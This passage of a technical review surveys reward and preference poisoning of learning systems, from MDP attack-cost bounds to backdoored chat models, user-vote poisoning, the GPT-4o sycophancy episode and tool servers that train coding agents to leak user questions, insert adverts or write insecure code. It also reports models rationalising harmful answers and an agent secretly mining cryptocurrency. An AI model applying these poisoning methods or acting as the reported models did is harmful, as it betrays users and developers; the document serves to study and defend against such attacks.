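If the learner's actions are within an average distance δ of the best ones, except with probability *p*, then the total cost over *T* training steps is at most (δ + *p*)Δ*T*. The MountainCar experiments, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, used 240,000 training steps. With Δ = 3 and δ + *p* = 0.05, the cost over that many steps is at most 36,000. An attack that also adds Δ to the reward of every target action costs 720,000. Unlike the regret bounds, this bound grows in proportion to *T* unless δ and *p* shrink during training.

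The experiments used standard deep learning algorithms on MountainCar and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The target policies ranged from random to expert behaviour. When Δ was large enough, the learners mostly took actions close to the target policy's. When it was too small, they sometimes behaved almost as if they hadn't been attacked. The attacker doesn't know the true rewards, so finding a large enough Δ takes guesswork.

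Xu and Singh also gave each attack a fixed total budget. The attack that rewarded target actions used up its budget early, and the true rewards that followed soon contradicted what the learner had been taught. The distance-based attack lasted longer because, even after its budget ran out, the learner seldom tried the actions that would have shown it had been misled, so it was slow to recover. The published version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), makes a wider claim, reporting efficient attacks in general environments against any learner that meets the assumption.

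### When rewards have to stay within their range

Giving a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for any other works in every finite MDP and keeps rewards between 0 and 1. This seems to contradict Rangi and colleagues' proof that some attacks fail when rewards must stay within that range.

Their counterexample is an environment with two states and two-step episodes. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving gives 1 in either. The target policy is to stay in both states. A learner that starts in the first state and stays twice gets 0.5 in total. If it moves to the second state and then stays, it gets 0.6 plus whatever reward the attacker allows for the move. Even if the attacker cuts that reward to 0, this total is higher than 0.5, so the target policy is not optimal.

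The attacker fails because Rangi and colleagues also forbid changes to the target actions' rewards, to keep the cost sublinear. Without that rule, the attacker can succeed within the range limit, but at a cost proportional to *T*. For example, the attacker can set the reward to 1 for staying and 0 for moving, so that staying twice earns 2, while moving and then staying earns 1. A learner that follows the target policy in the first state then receives 0.75 too much at every step, so a million episodes that start there cost about 1.5 million. Raising only the first reward for staying, from 0.25 to 0.36, would also make staying the better choice in that state, and would cost only 0.11 per episode.

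The rule may also be stricter than an attacker needs. Suppose every episode starts in the first state, and the attacker cuts the reward for staying in the second state from 0.6 to 0.1. Once the learner obeys, it never visits the second state, so this cut adds nothing more to the total change in rewards. Moving first is then worth only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for staying, and the total change the attack requires is small again.

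Rangi and colleagues find another way around the limit for an attacker who can also intercept actions. Whenever the learner tries to move, the attacker makes the machine stay and reports a reward of 0. The attempt no longer leads to the better state, so it earns 0 + 0.25, which is less than staying twice. This attack has a total cost of about √*T* against any learner with the best possible regret rate, and it requires no knowledge of the MDP. Changing actions alone isn't enough in the counterexample, because a blocked move that still gives a reward of 0.25 would only tie with staying.

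In a recommender with only one state, a non-target action cannot lead to a better state. That is why removing a rival's clicks was enough on the news site, even though clicks cannot go below 0.

### Testing whether an attack can be cheap

A defender would benefit from knowing in advance which target policies an attacker can impose with only a small total change to the rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for this in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of *d* features of the state and action. Ordinary finite MDPs are a special case, with a separate feature for every state-action pair. When actions share features, an attacker may be unable to lower one action's reward without affecting another's, as with the straight-line learner that could never prefer to go straight.

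The test looks for false reward weights θ† that give the target policy the largest possible margin:

$$\max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^{\dagger}}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad
\begin{cases}
Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,a) + \varepsilon \\
\phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta^{\dagger}_h = \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h \\
\|\theta^{\dagger}_h\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}
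\end{cases}$$

Here φ is the list of features and θ the true weights, with a separate set of weights for each step *h* of an episode. The first condition gives the target action a higher Q-value than any other action. The second keeps the target actions' rewards unchanged, so the attacker alters no rewards while the learner follows the target policy. Both apply only to states that the target policy visits. The third limits the size of the weights. The problem is convex and quick to solve when there are finitely many states and actions.

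If the largest ε is positive, the attacker can impose the target policy on any no-regret learner at a sublinear cost. If it is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the MDP "intrinsically robust" with respect to that target. The term means only that a successful attack on at least one standard learner would have a cost proportional to *T*, which may be no obstacle to someone with full control over the rewards.

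For example, a learner might choose between showing one advert and showing two, and assume that the reward is proportional to the number shown. The true rewards are 0.5 and 1, and the attacker wants it to show one. Keeping the reward for one advert at 0.5 fixes the slope of the line, so two adverts always look twice as good and the test gives a negative result. If the attacker instead sets the rewards to −0.01 for one advert and −0.02 for two, the slope turns negative and the learner chooses one. But the attacker then has to change the reward by 0.51 every time the learner shows one advert, which adds up to 510,000 over a million steps.

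The result also depends on the limit placed on the false rewards. For Rangi and colleagues' counterexample, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report an ε of −0.1 (0.5 minus 0.6). This is correct if rewards must stay between 0 and 1. With four state-action pairs, however, the program above limits the weights to 2, which would let the attacker set the reward for moving to −1 and make the target policy easily the best. A defender who relies on the test therefore has to enforce the limit used in the test on the real reward channel.

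They tried the test on three simulated control tasks, none of them truly linear. A neural network first learned features that made each task approximately linear, and the test then labelled the result vulnerable or robust. They collected 100 cases per task for each label and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. They measured success by whether the attacker's cumulative changes levelled off and by whether the learner's policy approached the target. The ranges in this table cover both measures.

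| Task | Target policy | Attack succeeded in cases labelled vulnerable | Attack failed in cases labelled robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91–94% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 98–100% | 88–92% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum at 90 degrees | 97–100% | 93–95% |

The labels predicted the outcomes well, but "robust" labels were less reliable than "vulnerable" ones. By the second measure, the attack succeeded in 12% of the MountainCar cases that the test had labelled robust. The policy comparison is also rough because it compares the networks' weights, and networks with different weights can behave alike.

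A more serious difficulty for a defender is that the same pendulum task was labeled both vulnerable and robust. Feature learning is partly random, so the label could change from one training run to the next. It applies only to the learned features and the chosen target policy, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to the original task. A designer could in principle choose features that make a particular harmful policy hard to teach, but would have to repeat the test for every harmful policy of concern.

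## Chat models trained on human preferences and user ratings

Training a chat model is much like choosing articles for the news site. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the answer to one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The main differences are that the reward comes from people's opinions of the answers, and that training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. This KL penalty makes some policies harder for an attacker to reach. It also makes random policies reachable, which no ordinary reward can make uniquely optimal without the penalty.

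### How preference training works

Developers begin with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and from example conversations. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual next steps. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. The reward model then learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. The standard assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

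$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, so developers add the penalty to keep the language model close to where it began. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the model receives

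$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the current model, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of 0.23 each time the model gives it. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm over the model's own answers.

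### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that earns the most after the penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/β), and *Z(x)* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why nothing does better, solve this formula for *r* and put the result into the quantity that training maximises:

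$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So π\* is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for π\* to earlier work. Their contribution was to solve it for the reward and build a training method on the result.

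Turned around, the formula tells an attacker what to pay for each answer. For a target policy π†, the rewards are

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\dagger}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With these rewards, exp(*r*/β) is the ratio of the target probability to the starting probability. Multiplying it by the starting probability gives exactly π†, so *Z* equals 1. This works for any target, as long as the starting model gives nonzero probability to every answer the target can produce. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the resulting policy.

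Suppose a model plays rock, paper and scissors with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and an attacker wants one third each. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the attacker sets rewards of −0.041 for rock, 0.011 for paper and 0.051 for scissors. At the target, all three moves are worth the same after the penalty. If the model played rock more often, the penalty on rock would rise and the other moves would become more attractive. Ordinary rewards include no such penalty, so the even mixture can at best tie with policies that favour one move.

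Deterministic policies, by contrast, are now reachable only approximately, because a finite reward never pushes another answer's probability to zero. This gives a defender little protection, since an attacker can bring the model as close to the target as they like by using larger rewards. An attacker who wants one particular answer only needs to give it a large enough reward, without knowing the starting probabilities. Producing an exact mixture of answers does require those probabilities, which anyone with a copy of the starting model can calculate.

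### One answer in a million

Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the answer the attacker wants, all other answers get a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. Raising the probability to 90% means raising the odds from one in a million to nine to one, a factor of about nine million. The reward for the attacker's answer must therefore be 0.1 × ln(9,000,000), or about 1.6.

If every reward has to lie between 0 and 1, the most the attacker can do is pay 1 for the wanted answer and 0 for the rest. This multiplies the odds by *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability reaches only about 2%. The result depends heavily on where the answer starts:

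| Starting probability | Reward advantage needed for 90% | Probability reached with rewards from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.91 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.14 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.37 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.60 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 2.29 | 0.002% |

In a finite Markov decision process without a KL penalty, a reward of 1 for the action a deterministic policy chooses in each state, and 0 for every other action, can make that policy optimal. Chat model training often adds this penalty to keep the model close to a reference model. Limiting the range of rewards can then keep answers that are rare under the reference model rare after training.

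The protection this gives depends on β. At 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues use for summarising text, the probability of the one-in-a-million answer rises only to about seven in a million. At 0.05 it rises to 99.8%. A strong penalty also limits honest training, because a good answer that starts out rare is just as hard to promote. The protection also weakens if a developer trains in rounds and measures each round's penalty from the latest model. Each round at β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds by another 22,000, so two rounds have the same effect as one round at 0.05.

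Scores learned from comparisons may have no range limit, even though each comparison provides only one bit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rare answer leads by 1.6 when raters prefer it 83% of the time. An attacker who supplied all the labels for that comparison could easily produce this lead, unless the developer clips the scores.

The starting probability also depends on how narrowly the attacker specifies the answer. If a model picks each word of a specific 100-word paragraph with a probability of 0.8, the whole paragraph has a probability of about one in five billion. An attacker who only wants the model to recommend a certain product can reward every answer that does so. If all these answers earn the same reward, the table applies to their total probability, which may start at several per cent.

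### Answers that never come up

The formula gives the optimum, but the model has to reach it by trial and error. The language model writes the answers itself, and only answers it writes can earn a reward. If training samples 100,000 answers to a prompt, a one-in-a-million answer has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once. If it never appears, the reward assigned to it has no effect, however large it is.

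Training also raises the probability of rare answers slowly. When an answer has probability *p* and earns a fixed amount more reward than the alternatives, the average update towards it at the start of training is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is one half and about 250,000 times smaller when *p* is one in a million.

Punishing the usual answers instead is inefficient, because by the formula the probability they lose goes to all the unpunished answers in proportion to their starting probabilities, and a very rare target gets a very small share. An attacker may do better by rewarding answers that come progressively closer to the target, or by finding prompts that make the target more likely. An attacker who can write answers into a stored training file avoids this problem.

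### A model rewarded for breaking its rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) came close to full control over the rewards of a working language model. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to answer harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and to refuse them otherwise. A judge model gave high scores to full, compliant answers to the rewritten requests, while complying with the plain versions lowered the reward.

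Before this training, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of rewritten test requests, so training had plenty of harmful answers to reward. After 60 training steps, the rate was 82%. The rate on plain requests barely changed. With β at 0.1, the formula gives a reward advantage of only about 0.4 for a rise from 8% to 82%.

The experiment mainly tested whether earlier training in good character would protect a model. Khursheed and colleagues used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach versions of gpt-oss-20b five rules, which included honesty and avoiding harm. These models learned the bad behaviour more slowly, reaching 60% after 60 steps, but after 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's. Models taught the same rules without the one about harm were delayed by about as much, so that rule in particular didn't cause the delay.

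Khursheed and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for following its rules on some of the other prompts during the harmful training, but the rate still reached 65%. These honest rewards may help so little because the formula applies to each prompt separately, so the best policy on the poisoned prompts does not depend on the rewards for the others. Honest rewards can interfere with the harmful training only because all prompts share the same network.

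The character training did affect the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same harmful training. In one case, the argument was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Reminding the character-trained models of their rules afterwards didn't bring the rate of harmful answers back near its old level.

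### Mislabelled comparisons

Few attackers could rewrite the whole reward in this way. An annotator paid to compare answers controls only some of the labels, and these have little effect on a question that many other people rate. Suppose honest raters always reject a false answer, and an attacker who always chooses it supplies 10% of the labels for that comparison. The reward model then learns to score the false answer 2.2 lower than the true one. The attacker would need half the labels to make the scores equal. An attacker with a small share of all the labels can therefore succeed only on comparisons that few honest raters label.

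*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a backdoor attack in which an annotator adds a secret word to harmful prompts and then marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Honest annotators never use the word, so their labels don't directly contradict the false ones. The attacker hopes the finished model will refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when the word appears.

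They simulated this with a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. A reward model trained on the clean data scored the safer answer higher in about 75% of test pairs. On prompts with the secret word, accuracy fell to 44% when 0.5% of the comparisons were false, and to about 30% when 4% were false. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same, so the usual tests would not have detected the problem.

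The chat model was harder to corrupt. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were false. The smaller reward model's accuracy with the secret word hardly differed between 4% and 5%, so its ranking of answers can't explain why the chat model changed at that point. Rando and Tramèr suggest that adding false labels makes the reward model favor harmful answers more strongly. They suggest that it also puts the secret word into more of the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which gives the chat model more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it. With a second pass of reinforcement learning, 3% was enough, though the backdoor was weaker. An attack limited to one topic, murder, also needed only 3%.

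These shares depend on the set-up. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer used the same prompts in both stages and didn't check the labels, both of which help the attacker. But they also had to work with answers that other models had written years before. An attacker rating the live model's answers could look for prompts that sometimes produce the desired answer, and might need fewer labels.

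### Choosing which labels to flip

Rando and Tramèr mostly picked the comparisons to corrupt at random. More recent work on direct preference optimisation (DPO) is about how few labels an attacker needs to change when choosing each one carefully. Rafailov and colleagues built this training method on the inverted formula, replacing the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π/π_ref). *Z(x)* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the language model's own probabilities predict which answer people prefer. Training fits these predictions to the labels as closely as possible, without training a separate reward model or generating new answers.

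Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse DPO for a simplified language model whose probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient until the gradient is zero. They prove that swapping the preferred and rejected answers in one comparison shifts the gradient by the same amount and in the same direction, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible swap in advance. The attacker then needs to find a set of swaps that together cancel the gradient at the target policy, so that training stops there.

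This gives a lower bound on the number of flips. If *g*† is the gradient of the honest objective at the target policy, an exact attack needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^{\dagger} \rVert_2}{2\beta}$$

of them, because no flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β. Yang and colleagues point out that a small β makes each flip weaker, so an attacker may need more flips. The benefit to a defender is smaller than the formula suggests, since much of *g*† also shrinks with β.

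The direction of the shifts matters as well as their size, and a varied dataset is harder to poison because its shifts overlap less. An attacker who has to cancel a gradient of length 10, with each flip contributing at most 1, may need only ten flips if all the shifts point the same way, but needs at least 100 if they are all at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues' bound covers the cases in between. In one of their synthetic datasets, where the greatest overlap between two shifts was 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1, this attack would need at least 21 flips.

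Even an attacker who can flip any number of comparisons is far from having full control. A file of 50 comparisons allows about 10¹⁵ sets of flips, each producing one trained policy, but the possible target policies form a continuum. Deciding whether any set of flips produces a policy close enough to a given target is NP-hard in general, so Yang and colleagues use approximate search methods.

They tested both methods on real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test with 50 comparisons, they created the target policy by flipping seven labels (14%), so a successful attack was certain to exist. Both methods found those same seven labels, and flipping them moved the trained policy 0.224 away from the honest one and to within 0.012 of the target. The test shows that an attacker can find such flips quickly. It doesn't show how many flips a target chosen for its harmfulness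 would need, or whether the methods work on large neural networks.

Later in the year, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) also proposed a defence, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It relies on the fact that flipping a label has an effect of the same size whichever answer is marked "preferred", so a defender can measure that size even in a poisoned dataset. Their main method removes the comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effect, without trying to identify which labels are false. A gentler version gives these comparisons less weight instead.

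In a deliberately severe test, 30% of 160,000 labels were false, and the outcome measured was the distance between the trained policy and one trained on honest labels. When the attacker simply flipped the most influential comparisons, removing those comparisons cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and reducing their weight cut it to 0.064. The gain was much smaller against flips chosen to reach a particular target. With an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distance was 0.130, and removing influential comparisons as well lowered it only to 0.118. A targeted attacker chooses flips for the direction as well as the size of their influence, so many of them remain after the most influential comparisons are removed.

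The defender also has to guess the maximum number of false labels. The guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, and the defence discards honest data if it is too high. In further experiments, when the attacker flipped a small share of the labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

### One user's votes

Annotators have passed some form of selection, but chat services also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from anyone with an account, and some developers train on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what a single hostile user could do with only prompts and votes.

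Such a user can't write the answers, so the sampling limit fully applies. Hillel and colleagues got around it with prompts that made the model choose at random between a true and a false statement. The user voted for the false one whenever it appeared. They aimed for roughly even odds, since votes have little effect on an answer that the model almost never gives or already gives every time. GPT-5, which they used only to check this step, produced the false statement 43% of the time.

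The experiment used an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which came from the attacker. Before training, the model chose the false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question that the false statement answered. The test questions contained none of the attacker's instructions, so the change would have affected every user of the model. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

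The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict that votes on a contrived prompt would change the answers to plain questions. They did so only because the network generalises from one to the other. Honest votes did little to undo the change, probably because hardly any of them concerned the same subject. In a test with false financial news, 100 false votes among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. The model already chose it 34% of the time before the attack, however, which made the attack easier.

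The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, and in most of these tests the model reverted to what it had learned before. Even with 5,000 false votes out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers. The exception was code, where after 200 false votes, 60% of the model's programs contained an insecure setting that the attacker had voted for. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it accept a new claim. The attack also worked when they trained the model with DPO, with effects they describe as comparable to those of their main training method. They report a figure of 11% for multiple-choice questions, relative to the model before any training, and 5% for open answers.

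These experiments used small models and simulated voters, and a large service would dilute false votes far more. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% of them had each rated one answer, 200 false votes would have been 0.004% of that week's ratings. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of false votes mattered more than their share, but they didn't test shares below about 1%.

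### Ratings without an attacker

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, though nobody had submitted false ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

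User ratings were one reward signal among several, and the formula helps explain how a minor signal can matter. When training adds up several weighted signals, their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose a model starts out flattering people in half of its answers, with β at 0.1. If the main signal scores flattering answers 0.3 lower, training reduces their share to about 5%. If the developer instead lowers the main signal's weight from 1 to 0.8 and gives the remaining 0.2 to user ratings, which score flattering answers 0.5 higher, the share falls only to about 20%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's account describes the same two changes, a weaker main signal and ratings that favour agreeable answers.

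The same calculation gives an upper limit on what an attacker with complete control of the ratings could do. A signal with a weight of 0.2 and a range from 0 to 1 can multiply an answer's odds by at most *e*², or 7.4. That would raise a habit from 10% to 45%, but a one-in-a-million answer would rise only to about seven in a million. Ratings with a small weight are therefore more dangerous when they reward behaviour that the model already shows fairly often, such as flattery.

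OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the new model did well on the other automated tests. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the ratings were misleading. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

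Meta has been more cautious with user feedback. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the models behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators, because user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The team tried predicting several user reactions, including emoji and written complaints, but kept only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user carried on talking within ten minutes. They used these only to select good answers as training examples. They say that using such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open problem.

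Some of Meta's routine data handling might also hinder an attacker. To get a balanced sample for training, Nie and colleagues remove some of the prompts that closely resemble one another and limit any one character to 3% of the conversations. If the same steps were applied to ratings, they would probably discard many of the near-identical prompts that a lone attacker would need to send, though an attacker who varied the wording enough could get more of them through.

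### How close each case comes to full control

The cases differ in how much of the feedback one party supplies and in what remains outside that party's reach:

| Case | Feedback supplied by the party | Outside its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Khursheed and colleagues' harmful training | Scores for all answers, through a judge model | Which answers the model tries |
| Yang and colleagues' label flips | 7 of 50 labels, chosen with knowledge of the whole file | The answers being compared and the size of each flip's effect |
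| Rando and Tramèr's annotator | About 5% of comparisons | The answers, and the rewards during reinforcement learning |
| Hillel and colleagues' user | 200 of 2,000 votes | The wording of the answers and everyone else's votes |
| GPT-4o's users | One signal among several | The other signals and all the weights |

The danger depends on what an attacker can change, as well as on the share of feedback they control. Hillel and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the attacker could write false answers directly into the training file, still with 200 examples out of 2,000. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 65% for the best attack that used only votes. In open answers, it repeated the falsehood 93% of the time, while the same number of votes had almost no effect. Restricting who can edit the stored answers may therefore matter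 more to a developer than reducing the number of ratings each user can submit.

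## Coding agents trained with automatic graders and outside tools

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits programs to complete a task. Its reward during training usually comes from an automatic grader, so an attacker has no annotator or user ratings to falsify. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls a common form of this training "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". But several other parties can affect the score, some without changing any rewards, and the agent may be able to change the grader.

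### One training step

Suppose the task is to fix a calendar program that gives the wrong weekday in leap years. The agent receives the program and a description of the bug, and makes, say, four separate attempts. In each attempt it can search the code, look things up with outside tools, edit files and run commands. After each attempt, the grader runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

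Many developers calculate the size of this change with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, *r̄* is the average reward over all attempts at the task, and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of everything the agent wrote in that attempt. If one attempt in four passes, its advantage is 1.73 and that of each other attempt is −0.58.

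This formula limits what an attacker can do with the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has no effect, because the division cancels it. Passing every attempt has no effect either, because all the advantages are then zero. The attacker has to make the attempts they want to reinforce score higher than others at the same task. But a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rare. For example, a single pass in sixteen attempts gets an advantage of 3.87.

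Different parties can influence the result at each stage:

| Stage | Who controls it | How they could move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Task and tests | Environment supplier | Write tests that accept a harmful program or reject a good one |
| Reference answers and earlier training examples | Dataset author | Supply wrong answers, or teach the model a habit before reinforcement learning begins |
| Tool calls | Tool operator | Help the attempts that use the tool to succeed |
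| Test run | The agent, if it can edit the tests | Replace the tests with ones that always pass |
| Score | Whoever runs the grader | Change a fail to a pass, or a pass to a fail |
| Update | Other machines in shared training | Contribute attempts that pass but contain something unwanted |

Whoever runs the grader comes closest to full control over the rewards. A tool operator or another machine can usually induce only behaviour that someone else's grader accepts, though this still includes a wide range of behaviour.

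### A tool that gives correct answers

A tool operator can teach a model a harmful habit even when every reward is correct. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrated this on the open model Qwen3-8B and on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks were maths, database and multiple-choice questions rather than whole programming projects, but the models could run shell commands, as coding agents do.

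The attack starts before reinforcement learning, during training on example conversations. The attacker adds examples in which the assistant sends the user's question to the attacker's server and builds its answer from the reply. After this stage, the models contacted the server on at most 0.2% of prompts, so a developer who tested them would probably not have noticed the attack.

The developer then runs GRPO with clean questions and an uncompromised grader. Whenever the model happens to contact the server, the server looks up the question in public datasets and returns the correct answer. That attempt passes, often in a group where others fail, so training makes such calls more likely. By the end of training, the models contacted the server on 40% to 98% of training questions, depending on the model and the run. On questions from two datasets not used in training, the rate was 13% to 30%.

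The change can be sudden: Qwen3-8B's measured call rate stayed at 0% for 144 steps, then was close to 100% by step 300. Lai and colleagues list settings of 16 questions per step and four attempts per question, so a call rate of 0.2% would produce about one call every eight steps. They also report that attempts with calls had higher advantages than other attempts from about step 80, so a few calls must have occurred before the measured rate rose. As with chat models, rewards can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces. When they repeated the procedure on a model with a smaller share of poisoned examples (2%), calls never became common.

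The developer would have had reason to be pleased with the training, since in one run Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% as its call rate rose from 2% to 97%. The KL penalty did little to prevent the rise in calls. By the formula for chat models, with the penalty's weight at 0.04, a lead of 0.5 in average reward can multiply the odds of a call by more than 200,000.

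The attacker can also restrict the calls to prompts that contain a trigger phrase. Lai and colleagues used an instruction to answer with a single letter as the trigger. This instruction is common in multiple-choice datasets, so clean training data contained it often enough for the rewards to take effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 called the server on about 73% of prompts with the phrase and 7% of those without it. On unseen questions, Qwen3-8B's rates were about 30% and zero. With the trigger, the attack took a few dozen poisoned examples on Qwen3-8B, compared with about 3,000 without one. It took nine on Claude Haiku 4.5.

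If the setting is modeled as a Markov decision process, the server's reply is part of the next state, so this attacker controls some of the transitions and none of the rewards. The attack on transitions by Rakhsha and colleagues makes other actions worse, while this one makes the target action better. This attack can't teach every policy because, as Lai and colleagues point out, training would suppress a planted habit that lowered the reward and wouldn't amplify one unrelated to it. But the grader checks only the final answer, so the attacker can pair a correct answer with anything the grader ignores.

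Lai and colleagues used this to give Qwen3-8B a preference for Bambu Lab, a maker of 3D printers. The server sent the correct answer with a request to copy a recommendation for the brand. The model copied it, and because one advantage applies to everything the model writes in an attempt, training reinforced the advertisement along with the answer. Asked 103 new questions about which 3D printer to buy, the model mentioned Bambu Lab 68% of the time, up from 7% at the start of training. In another test, the server attached insecure code instead. Training then changed the policy itself, so the attacker eventually no longer needed the server. Among answers the model wrote without contacting the server, the share of insecure programs rose from 6% to 72%, while a model that had seen no poisoned examples stayed at 2%.

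Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, replying that the message seemed to be an attempt to make it promote a product. It was still vulnerable to the rest of the attack, in which every call reveals a user's question to the attacker.

The experimental conditions favoured the attacker. The models had network access during training, and the server's list of answers covered every question, including those in the two unseen datasets. Detection was also weak. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses, but none of the 13 was a call to the server. A model acting as an auditor raised 22 flags, one of which was correct, but that figure doesn't show how many calls it missed. Both methods read only transcripts, whereas a log of network connections should reveal repeated calls to an unknown address. Lai and colleagues mention a similar case in which Alibaba's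 ROME agent opened a hidden outside connection during reinforcement learning and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, and the cloud firewall raised the alarm.

### Poisoned datasets and models

To plant the habit, the attacker needs access to an earlier stage of training. This may not be difficult, because many developers build on models and datasets made by others. In the same month, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) described for Microsoft, in *Trained to betray*, how attacks on this supply chain can hijack coding agents. They warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer.

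Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways a downloaded model can be dangerous. The file may contain malware that runs when someone loads the model, which ordinary security scanners can look for. Or the model may have learned dangerous behaviour that it shows only under certain conditions. That behaviour is stored in the weights, so there is no malicious program for a malware scanner to find.

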